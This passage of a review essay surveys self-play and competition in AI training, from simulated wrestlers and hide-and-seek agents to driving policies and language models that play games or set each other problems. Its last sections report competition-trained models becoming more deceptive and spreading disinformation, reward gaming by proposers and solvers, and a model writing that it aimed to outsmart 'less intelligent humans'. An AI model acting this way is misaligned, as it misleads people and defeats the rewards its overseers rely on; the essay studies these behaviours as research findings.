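The third structure arises when individuals join into a larger unit, as cells did in animals. Biologists call this a *major evolutionary transition*. The larger unit can organise cooperation and divide labour among its members, but the members usually become simpler. Insects in specialised castes have smaller brains, and so do domesticated mammals. Self-domestication could therefore make a group of agents more capable while making each agent less intelligent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues regard human culture as a partial exception. Language lets groups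 store knowledge outside any one brain, and people move between overlapping groups instead of merging into one.

They state that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", and that each mechanism has had only partial success on its own. They propose combining the mechanisms, letting some emerge and building in others, such as curiosity or the ability to copy. They argue for this from biology and report no experiment in which the combination works. The closest result they cite is from Nisioti and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that agents are best at discovering inventions that depend on earlier ones when the agents share experience in groups whose connections change.

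Work from 2025 and 2026 only indirectly tests the claim that memory and competition together are not enough to produce compounding innovation. Two 2026 studies included both. The Core War experiment by Kumar and colleagues kept past champions, and the programming contests of Yang and colleagues let models save code and notes. Progress still slowed in Core War and stalled in some of the contest games, which fits the claim.

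However, neither experiment had a population whose members taught one another, and as of 2025 Rosseau and colleagues had still not run their planned test of evolving families of agents. The statement therefore remains plausible for agents that learn from scratch in a simulated world, but researchers have hardly tried the combination that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues recommend. The statement is harder to apply to language models, which begin with much of the culture people have accumulated.

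## Whether skills learned by competing carry over to other tasks

Even endless competition would be of little practical use if the agents learned only how to win it. In a 2018 lecture at MIT, transcribed as *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, Sutskever said the biggest open question about self-play was how to get agents trained this way to solve "a battery of tasks that is useful for us". People would set those tasks from outside the competition. He thought self-play could teach a broad set of skills, but warned that it was hard to control which ones.

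*Transfer* is the use of skills learned in one setting to perform or learn better in another. In a *zero-shot* test, an agent faces a new task without any training on it. In a *fine-tuning* test, it trains on the new task, and researchers compare it with a new agent that starts from random weights:

gain from transfer = (experienced agent's score after n episodes) − (new agent's score after n episodes)

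Here n counts only the episodes spent on the new task. The experienced agent's earlier training, which may have been enormous, counts as free.

Agents that learn without human data are the cleanest test of Sutskever's question, because they cannot have picked up general skills from human examples.

### Wrestlers in the wind

Sutskever's own evidence was a video of a simulated sumo wrestler. With its opponent gone, the wrestler kept its balance while large random forces pushed it. He said it could do this because it had trained against an opponent that pushed it.

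Bansal and colleagues measured this effect by putting a humanoid trained in the sumo game alone in the ring. They replaced its information about the opponent with zeros, gave it 50 time steps to steady itself and then began pushing it. They pushed it towards the edge of the ring in half the episodes and towards the centre in the other half. For comparison, they used a humanoid that had learned to walk in an environment with no opponent. An episode ended when the humanoid fell or left the ring, or after 500 steps.

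| Strength of the force | Steps survived by the wrestler | Steps survived by the walker |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler lasted about twice as long as the walker under the weakest force and 30% longer under the strongest, although it had never encountered wind before. But staying upright under a push is a large part of sumo, so the two tasks were very similar. The walker was also a weak baseline. It had learned to move forward, which may have carried it towards the edge of the ring. An agent that had practised standing alone under random pushes would have been a stronger baseline. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show that competition is a better way to learn balance.

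### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues ran a broader test on the agents that had gone through six stages of strategy in hide-and-seek. They wrote five single-agent tasks with the same controls, senses and kinds of object as the game. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with new agents and with agents trained on a curiosity reward.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
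|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six random rooms, then go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
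| Construction from blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as new agents, but slightly slower to learn |

In the counting test, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small addition that read the answer from the agent's memory. In the other four tests, they reset the last layer of the agent's networks and then let the whole agent continue to learn. Most results come from three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

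The failure on shelter construction is surprising because hiders spend much of each game building shelters. Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were *entangled*, meaning that an agent could not easily separate a skill from the situation in which it had learned it. A hider may know how to enclose itself before the seekers start moving but have no general skill of enclosing things that it could apply to a cylinder. The researchers conjecture that the three successes came from reusing the network's representations of rooms and objects. Better results on the other two tasks would have required reusing skills, which they consider much harder.

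They also tested agents from each of the six stages. Later agents did better on the tests of navigation and memory, and an agent from the last stage scored 20% higher on lock and return than one from the first. If the arms race had been producing general skills, later agents should have done better on the other tests too. But on the two building tasks, an agent from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as later ones. In the counting test, an agent from the first stage beat every agent it was compared with, and later agents lost the ability.

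The agents coped better with small changes that made hide-and-seek harder than with new uses for the same boxes. When Baker and colleagues used more hiders (four to six) or more ramps (three or four) than in training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. They suggested that agents might learn more reusable skills if they had to use them in more varied situations.

### Many games instead of one

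In 2021, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team tried training on that kind of variety and described the results in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Its simulated world, XLand, is a three-dimensional playground of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Software generates the landscape and also the game, by giving each player a goal made from a small vocabulary of relations such as *near*, *on*, *see* and *hold*. For example, it can express hide-and-seek with two goals:

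- Seeker: see the opponent.
- Hider: do not let the opponent see me.

A player receives a reward at every time step in which its goal is true. A goal can combine several relations and offer alternatives, such as holding a yellow sphere or standing near a purple cube. The same software produces contests, cooperative games and games in which the players can ignore each other, depending on how their goals relate. The other players are also agents from the training process, so the same game can become harder as they improve.

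The software trained an agent on a generated task only if the agent did not already score highly on it, the agent usually did better than a policy that acted at random, and the random policy did badly. This excluded tasks that were too easy, too hard or solvable by accident. Each new generation of agents began by imitating the best agent of the generation before. The last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

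DeepMind tested its final agents on games and landscapes left out of training, including hand-written versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag. Without further training, the agents earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. When they had no ready solution, they often moved objects around until their goal was met, then left things as they were. Some used objects as simple tools, for instance to make a ramp. With half an hour of extra training, they adapted to some difficult new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all.

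This is much better transfer than the hide-and-seek agents showed, but an agent can earn *some* reward without playing well. Moving objects until something works is also a general method only where most goals are about the positions of objects. In every test, the agents had the same body as in training and received a goal in the vocabulary they had trained on. XLand's goals could not include counting boxes or explaining a plan.

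XLand gives a partial answer to Sutskever's question. A person can give its agents a new task by writing a goal, because the agents have learned to read goals. However, they learned this by training on hundreds of thousands of tasks set by software that people wrote. People designed the vocabulary, the objects, the reward and the rule for selecting tasks, so they wrote a language for tasks instead of writing each task. It is also hard to tell how much of the agents' ability came from their rivals and how much from the variety of goals, since both changed throughout training.

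#### AdA

Results from DeepMind's next agent, AdA, suggest that skills carry over because the training goals are varied. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an extended version of XLand with rules that transform objects. For example, touching a black cube with a yellow pyramid might turn both into a purple sphere, and the agent may have to discover this rule itself. AdA gets several attempts at each task, but its network's weights stay fixed, so it has to experiment and use what it remembers in later attempts. On new hand-written tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players.

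In AdA's main experiments, a single agent trained without opponents on tasks that an automatic procedure selected for difficulty. In the two-player version, both agents had the same goal. The most adaptable XLand agents therefore learned mainly from a varied supply of suitable tasks that did not come from rivals. This is good evidence for curricula, but it weakens the case for using competition to produce them.

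*Meta-learning* means training an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In the 2018 lecture, Sutskever said its main limitation was that training and test tasks had to come from the same distribution. AdA's test tasks were new combinations of familiar objects, relations and kinds of rule, so its success is consistent with that limitation.

### Drivers that learned from one another

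The strongest case of transfer from self-play is a driving policy that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained in Gigaflow, a traffic simulator built at Apple, and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Up to 150 road users share each simulated town, and the same network controls all of them, though each has its own destination to reach. They compete for space on the road, but none wins by making another lose, so the self-play is not zero-sum.

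The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training and never saw a human drive. The researchers then tested it zero-shot on three public benchmarks, against methods that other researchers had trained or designed by hand for each one:

| Benchmark | Self-play driver | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

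All scores are out of 100. The CARLA drives are one to three kilometres long and include staged emergencies, such as a pedestrian running into the road. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios last 8 to 14 seconds and start from recordings of real traffic. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one. They multiplied the distance covered, as a percentage of the recorded human driver's distance and capped at 100%, by the share of scenarios in which the car neither collided nor left the road. The best specialist on Waymax, which had learned by imitating human drivers, collided in 4.6% of scenarios, compared with 0.4% for the self-play driver.

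The researchers examined all 187 collisions their driver had in Waymax's 44,097 scenarios and judged that it could have avoided only five. In the other 182, either cars controlled by the benchmark caused the collision or the scenario began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

In the nuPlan and Waymax tests, the surrounding cars start where real cars were on real roads, but a simple formula then controls them, speeding them up towards a desired speed and slowing them as the gap ahead closes. In Waymax, they also follow the recorded paths. The abstract's description of the driver as performing "amidst human drivers" therefore needs qualifying, because the other cars' reactions are largely artificial.

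Another test, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The self-play driver scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best model that had learned from recordings and 0.72 for the recordings themselves. A simulation in which no road user moved scored 0.50, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. The self-play driver was relatively poor at matching human speeds.

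The policy averaged three million kilometres between incidents when driving among copies of itself under cautious settings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note for reference that Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the policy's average is weak evidence of how often it would crash among people, because every other driver followed the same policy.

#### Why the skills transferred

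The training world resembled the tests in most of the ways that mattered. Gigaflow and the benchmarks both gave the policy information about road edges, lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, and about the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so it never had to recognise a car in a camera image. In both, the aim was to reach a place without hitting anything or breaking the rules of the road.

CARLA is the weakest test of transfer, because the training towns were 128 stretched, skewed or mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps. nuPlan and Waymax are better tests because they use real streets. Gigaflow's maps are entirely synthetic (*TerraZero*, 2026), so the policy had never seen those road layouts. Some nuPlan recordings come from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and the mirrored maps probably helped with that.

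The researchers also varied the training world more widely than the tests. Vehicles ranged from the size of a pedestrian to a large van, and drivers differed in how strongly they disliked collisions, discomfort and red lights. For a collision at v metres per second, a driver received:

reward = −(α + 0.1v), with α drawn at random between 0 and 3

At 20 metres per second, a reckless driver with α = 0 lost 2 points, while the most cautious lost 5. Each driver could observe only its own settings, so it had to be ready for others to drive badly. To make the traffic even less predictable, the simulator briefly hid other vehicles from up to 5% of drivers and made up to 10% brake without warning. It also turned off traffic lights at random, which helped in nuPlan, where recorded signals are often wrong.

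Sutskever had described the same technique, randomising the simulation, in 2018 for a robot arm pushing a hockey puck. OpenAI's researchers trained the arm's policy with random friction and masses, and it then worked better on the real robot. The technique works when real conditions fall within the simulated range or close to it. For example, Gigaflow's red lights lasted no more than ten seconds, but its drivers also waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks.

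Hand-written rewards accounted for the rest of the resemblance. The reward function, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call "minimalistic", has nine parts, including penalties for leaving the road, reversing, braking hard and crossing a stop line on red. The drivers learned to merge and turn left across traffic by dealing with one another, without a script, but the researchers specified most of what good driving means. Sutskever wanted to know how to get useful work out of agents that had been pursuing something else. Gigaflow avoided that problem by making the useful task, driving, the goal of self-play.

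Later work examined a poorer match between the training world and the test. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied Gigaflow's ideas to a single map, of the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting drivers did worse than Gigaflow's on CARLA and Waymax. They exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. An agent that trains among copies of itself can learn to expect cooperation, and Gigaflow included erratic drivers to prevent this. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a driver can adapt to a new city through self-play on that city's map, without recordings of people driving there. In this approach, developers bring the training world closer to the target instead of relying on the driver's existing skills to carry over.

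Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledged that they had worked only in simulation and had mostly left out perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) partly addresses these limits, reporting that driving skills from self-play carried over to real-world sensor data after the part of the system that interprets images was lightly adapted. The gap between self-play and human driving behaviour may be harder to close. According to *SPACeR* (2025), drivers that only maximise reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Its method rewards self-play drivers for resembling a model of human driving, which brings human data back into the training.

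#### Did it need rivals that learn?

Gigaflow's success doesn't show that self-play was necessary. Its fast simulator, varied towns and detailed reward might have been enough with scripted traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly. The learning policy controlled only its own car in one version, and also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles in the other. The two did about equally well on average over six tests, although the self-play versions received twice as many training updates. If that holds more widely, most of the benefit comes from practising in varied traffic, whether or not the learning policy controls the other cars.

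Drone racing provides evidence that training against rivals helps skills carry over. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained some drones to win races against each other and others to fly alone, rewarding the solo drones for progress along the course. Both groups used the same simulator, random variations and hardware. The racers learned to overtake and block, and their policies worked more reliably on real drones than the solo policies did. They also coped to some extent with opponents they had not met in training.

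This comparison isolates the effect of competition better than the sumo or driving experiments do, although the two groups also differed in how detailed their rewards were. Rewarding a drone for following a course prescribes a way of flying that may work poorly when there are obstacles or when the real machine handles differently, whereas rewarding it for winning lets it learn how to fly. The result shows that competition can help a skill carry over from a simulator to the real world, but the task was still racing.

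### Sutskever's later judgement

By 2025, Sutskever had become more doubtful. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked him why nobody had publicly made self-play work for language models. He answered that self-play as people had practised it was "too narrow", good only for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills.

Self-play can teach physical control as well as strategy if the contest requires it and the simulation is good enough. The wrestlers learned balance, the drones learned to fly at the limits of their hardware, and Gigaflow's drivers learned to merge, turn and plan a route around an obstruction. Merging involves some negotiation, but keeping a car in its lane does not.

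Agents that learned to wrestle by competing could resist a different kind of push, and agents that learned to drive that way could handle unfamiliar streets, but both were using the same body for nearly the same goal. When Baker and colleagues kept the body and the objects but changed the goal, most of the advantage from competing disappeared. XLand's agents could switch goals because people had given them many goals to practise, and AdA became more adaptable without any rivals. In these experiments, agents gained breadth from the range of tasks and worlds that people built, and competition made them better within that range.

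Sutskever thought narrowness was a problem beyond self-play too. In the same interview, he compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. He expected the second to have the better career, and said that current AI models were like the first, only more so. An agent that has played hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek is an even more extreme case. Its skill might come from having met nearly every situation in the game, and if so, there is no reason to expect that skill to help with other tasks.

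He also thought that competition had found a use in other forms, such as debates between models and contests in which one model looks for mistakes in another's work. These start with models that have already learned from human text, as do the experiments in which language models became better at mathematics by playing games. Such a model gets much of its breadth from that text, so competition only has to improve skills it already has.

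## Competition among models already trained on human data

*Pretraining* is the first stage of a large model's training. It uses a very large body of human-made data, such as text, which records much of what people have learned from one another. The hide-and-seek agents had to develop every ability they used, but a pretrained model can already read a game's rules and describe a bluff, so competition only has to refine such abilities.

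Prior training on human data makes the results of competition harder to interpret. If a model gets better at mathematics after playing poker, it may have learned something from the game, or the game may only have led it to use abilities it already had. These experiments therefore need careful controls. In most of them, either models play games against themselves or one model sets problems for another to solve.

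### Language models that play games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a negotiation over resources. Training repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a game, and one model plays both sides. An instruction tells it which player it is.
2. On each turn, the model reads a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and then gives a move.
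3. At the end, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.
4. The training algorithm makes the text that led to better results than expected more likely, including the reasoning, and the text that led to worse results less likely.

What counts as "expected" depends on the role, because the player who moves first at noughts and crosses has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline b for each role in each game:

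b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

R is the result of a game, and A is the credit the model's text receives. If the first player has averaged +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, so the model gets less credit for a win that came partly from moving first.

Without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning within about 200 training steps. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, responses stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters and scores rose.

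#### The gains and the controls

The table shows average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics. SPIRAL did not train the models on any of these tests. A number such as 4B is a model's size in billions of parameters, and "Base" marks a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
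| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The imitators learned from 25,000 games won by a larger model. On the smallest model, imitation produced more than half of SPIRAL's gain, so some of the benefit comes from seeing well-reasoned play. Doubling the number of games made little difference.

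Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent. A reward can improve a pretrained model by strengthening useful behaviors it already has, without teaching it anything new. To test for this, they used an opponent that moved at random, and training collapsed. Against a fixed opponent, one of Google's smaller Gemini models, the learner improved for a while and then levelled off. Its win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, while its win rate in self-play stayed between 50% and 53%.

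The researchers concluded that the learner had started exploiting a fixed style of play. The win rate alone doesn't establish this, since a 62.5% win rate gives a variance of 0.23, almost as high as in an even match. The learner's early losses may have mattered more, since they gave it little to learn from. Either way, the control suggests that a learner learns more from a well-matched opponent than from a fixed one.

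It is less clear that the games created new abilities. Training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did. Llama and DeepSeek-Distill, which had already received further training after pretraining, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. In Pig Dice, a game outside the training set, the base model won 0.2% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97.6%, as did an ordinary instruction-following model. Training on noughts and crosses is unlikely to have taught the model much about dice, so it probably learned to follow rules and give usable answers.

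SPIRAL's model also showed signs of real skill. On harder versions of the three games, such as noughts and crosses on a 5-by-5 board, it won 36.1% of games on average, compared with 18.4% for the imitator and 11.0% for the base model. Another language model classified the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, SPIRAL's model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for them.

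These results partly answer Sutskever's complaint that self-play is too narrow, because competing at a three-card game improved the model's mathematics. But the model had learned the mathematics in pretraining, and it seems mainly to have learned from the games to apply it more carefully. Gains also levelled off with longer training.

### Models that set problems for each other

SPIRAL needs people to design its games. A *proposer-solver* system has a model write the problems as well. Often a single model plays both roles, with different instructions for each:

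1. The proposer writes a problem.
2. A program, a document or a judge provides a way to check the answer.
3. The solver tries the problem several times and receives a reward for each correct answer.
4. The proposer receives a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.

The proposer and solver are only partly opposed. A proposer that wrote impossible problems would get little or no reward, so it does better when the solver has some success.

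Each problem in Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025) consists of a short computer program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. If the program doubles a number, the solver might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 6, or write the program from examples such as 3 → 6 and 5 → 10. The computer runs each proposed program twice to get the correct output and to reject programs that behave randomly. The researchers started the process with one program, which returned its input unchanged.

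*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, with no outside check. The Solver answers each of the Challenger's questions several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the proposer a document that the solver cannot see. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the document, which provides both new material and a check.

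In SPICE, the proposer's questions changed during training. For example, given a passage about the solar system, the proposer asked early in training for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later, it invented an alien moon that produces perfect eclipses and asked for the distance to the aliens' star. The solver had to work out that the moon and the star must appear the same size in the sky.

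#### Paying for problems of the right difficulty

Let p be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Absolute Zero pays its proposer 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. This excludes impossible and trivial problems but pays most for problems that the solver almost never solves. SPICE instead pays most for an even chance of success:

reward = exp(−[p(1 − p) − 0.25]² / 0.02)

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used a simpler rule with the same peak, 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. Their solver writes reports, summaries and plans, which have no single correct answer, so p is its average score on a checklist. The rules compare as follows:

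| Solver's success, p | Absolute Zero | SPICE | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 7/8 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues compared reward rules within SPICE. Their own rule gave an average test score of 44.9, R-Zero's gave 43.6, and Absolute Zero's gave 40.7. R-Zero's rule gives the highest reward when half the solver's answers agree with the most common one. These results support the earlier argument that agents learn most from evenly matched opponents.

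A solver can also succeed half the time by luck. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, therefore had the proposer write a hint for each problem and measured how much it helped:

regret = (average reward with the hint) − (average reward without it)

This approach adapts PAIRED's idea of regret, with the hinted solver taking the place of the second agent. In one task, the hint raised the solver's average reward from 0 to 1, for a regret of 1. In another, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.65, for a regret of 0.35. Regret makes up 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of its unaided attempts. The proposer therefore earns the most reward for a problem that the solver wins about half the time alone and nearly always with the hint.

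SPADE's proposer also writes whole interactive programs rather than only questions. These include games in which the solver must probe a hidden system over many turns, and simulated software tools that the solver must use to carry out instructions. Each program includes the code that checks whether the solver has succeeded.

#### What the solvers gained

Absolute Zero raised a 7B programming model's combined average on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3B to 13.2 at 14B, and the 3B model stopped improving on tasks similar to its training while the larger ones continued. Most of the 7B model's gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice problems were about programs.

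For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues reported gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning on Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers behind SPICE ran both earlier systems themselves, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a larger model that did not learn | 43.0 | 45.6 |
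| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

SPICE's advantage came largely from its 20,000 documents. In a separate test, performance reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Mathematical documents gave the best mathematics scores, and more general documents gave the best general reasoning scores. The phrase "zero data" in the titles of R-Zero and Absolute Zero means that they need no human-written problems, but their models had already learned from human text. SPICE draws on human text again through its documents.

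SPADE's largest model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 50.2 to 58.3 over eight tests. The same model reached 53.0 when it trained on a fixed set of 400 environments built by people. SPADE gained 18.3 points on generated mathematical puzzles but only 1.3 and 0.9 on two competition mathematics tests. When the proposer wrote simulated tools instead of games, the solver's skills carried over to new tests, but the gains were larger on tests that resembled its training. It gained 13.9 points on the most similar test, 5.7 on the next and 3.6 on the least similar.

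In SCOPE, average scores on open-ended tasks rose in each of three rounds, with the smallest gain in the last round for all three models. One 7B model started at 24.4 and gained 6.5, 2.1 and 1.8 points. Its final score of 34.8 was slightly higher than the 33.4 scored by a model trained on about 9,000 human-selected prompts. The models also improved on short factual questions, which SCOPE did not train them on.

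#### How much the proposer's learning adds

If competition drives the gains, a proposer that learns should be much better than one that doesn't. The evidence is mixed. In Absolute Zero, leaving the proposer untrained reduced the score only from 46.8 to 45.4, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that training it may not be the most important part for now. Preventing the proposer from seeing earlier problems lowered the score more, to 43.8.

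SPICE and SCOPE provide stronger support. A fixed copy of SPICE's solver answered 55% of the questions from an early proposer but only 35% of those from a late one, so the proposer was learning to write harder questions. Against a fixed early proposer, the solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85%, leaving it fewer questions to learn from. In SCOPE, training with a fixed proposer brought no further improvement after the first round.

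SPADE's most dramatic result is harder to interpret because the experiment removed two things at once. Without a trained proposer or a memory of earlier environments, the solver fell to 40.5, well below its untrained score. Training on a fixed set of environments written by the stronger model GPT-5.5 raised the solver to 53.0, a gain about a third as large as SPADE's, though this setup also had no memory of earlier environments. The researchers think a proposer that learns helps more as training continues, because several of the reduced versions peaked early and then declined.

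Other groups have extended the design. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to searching for information, and *LongZero* (2026) to reasoning over long documents. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to questions about images and adds a third role that writes code to draw the images. The published experiments mostly use small models, so they provide little evidence of how much competition would add to the strongest ones.

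### How the training breaks down

A proposer can earn its reward without producing anything useful. In SCOPE, the proposer learned to write generic tasks unrelated to the document it was given. Kwan and colleagues prevented this by having a frozen copy of the original model check every task. A task counted only if it related to the document and named people or things clearly enough for the solver to look them up.

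The same frozen copy grades the answers, and it tends to give long ones higher scores. Without a limit on length, SCOPE's solver learned to write longer and longer answers. SCOPE therefore multiplies the score by a factor that stays at 1 up to a certain length and then falls smoothly to nearly zero. The judge's main weakness was in writing the checklists, which it did less well than applying them.

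Errors can also build up when nothing outside the models checks the answers. SPICE reports that R-Zero improved at first but got worse after three or four rounds. The share of its training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the Solver was often rewarded for agreeing with its own mistakes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this by giving R-Zero's proposer some human examples to imitate and choosing medium-difficulty problems from both human and generated sets.

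Running a program prevents wrong answers but doesn't stop a proposer from repeating tasks. When SPADE's proposer had no documents to draw on, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By one measure of diversity, 100 of its environments contained only about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had documents. The difficulty reward cannot prevent this by itself, because a proposer can keep earning it by repeating one kind of task that the solver succeeds at half the time.

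Piao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher*, saw a milder version of this in a system that writes research reports. The proposer's tasks clustered around one topic until the researchers gave it different combinations of earlier tasks to work from. The judge also adds new grading criteria during training, including penalties for tricks the solver has learned. Half the training tasks come from a human-made set. The solver's score on the human-made tasks rose during training while its score on generated tasks stayed level, which suggests that the proposer made harder tasks as the solver improved.

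With SPADE's 4B and 8B models, hints also often misled the solver, so measured regret was negative for long stretches. Those models still improved, but their proposers were learning from a noisy signal. SPADE acknowledges that a proposer cannot write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express. Documents and memory delay the collapse in variety, but the experiments are too short to show that they prevent it indefinitely.

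### Debates, proofs and robot football

Sutskever told Patel that debate and prover-verifier training are descendants of self-play. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which was more convincing. In prover-verifier training, a prover writes a solution and a verifier tries to tell whether it is correct. According to SPIRAL, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game in 2024 to make a model's solutions easier to follow.

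Competition in these designs mainly serves to expose errors. Rewarding one model for finding false steps gives the other an incentive to avoid them. This works only if finding real errors is the best way to win. A judge biased toward long answers, as SCOPE's was, could reward a debater for making longer arguments.

Sutskever also expected competition to make models more varied. He attributed their similarity to pretraining, because companies use much the same data. He argued that if several agents work on a problem and can see one another's approaches, each has a reason to try something different. The collapse in SPADE doesn't refute this, because a single model played both roles and had no rival to differ from. But the programs that Kumar and colleagues evolved in Core War became more alike in how they performed, so competition can also favour one general-purpose strategy.

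Pretraining can also give robots a starting point for self-play. *Physical Self-Play* (2026), by the robotics company Skild AI, describes how the company trained a humanoid robot to play football. It started with S1, a model pretrained on sources that include videos of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots. In simulation, the robot played against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. It could barely walk in the first few simulated months. After 140 simulated years, it could dribble, shield the ball and tackle, and the company then transferred the policy to a physical robot.

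In its own account, Skild AI gives no match results or success rates and does not compare S1 with a policy that started from random weights, so it is impossible to tell how much pretraining contributed. The company argues that self-play can take robots beyond the human ability in their training data. That is plausible, since self-play took Go programs beyond human level, but the company also says that robot football is still far below human level. It plans to extend the method to everyday tasks, where success may be harder to define than in football.

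### What else competition teaches

A model that competes learns whatever wins, which may include behaviour that nobody wanted. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences:

| Contest | Gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
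| Attracting attention on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even when instructed to stay truthful. A rise of 188.6% means nearly three times as much disinformation, though it doesn't indicate how common disinformation was at the start. The audiences were simulated, and real people might notice more or fewer of the lies. El and Zou attribute the change to competitive pressure. But a model with no rivals might also learn to mislead if its reward depended only on the audience's approval, so the reward may matter more than the competition.

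Some games reward deception, as poker does with bluffing. SPIRAL's model also got better at a game called Truth and Deception, which it had not been trained on, and its win rate rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. Liu and colleagues count this as strategic reasoning. Their results don't show that the model became less honest elsewhere, but they tested it on games and examinations, which would not reveal such a change.

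During Absolute Zero training, a Llama model wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended further research on safety. They saw several worrying passages like this, all from the Llama model, but did not establish whether competition caused them.

#### Learning to please the grader

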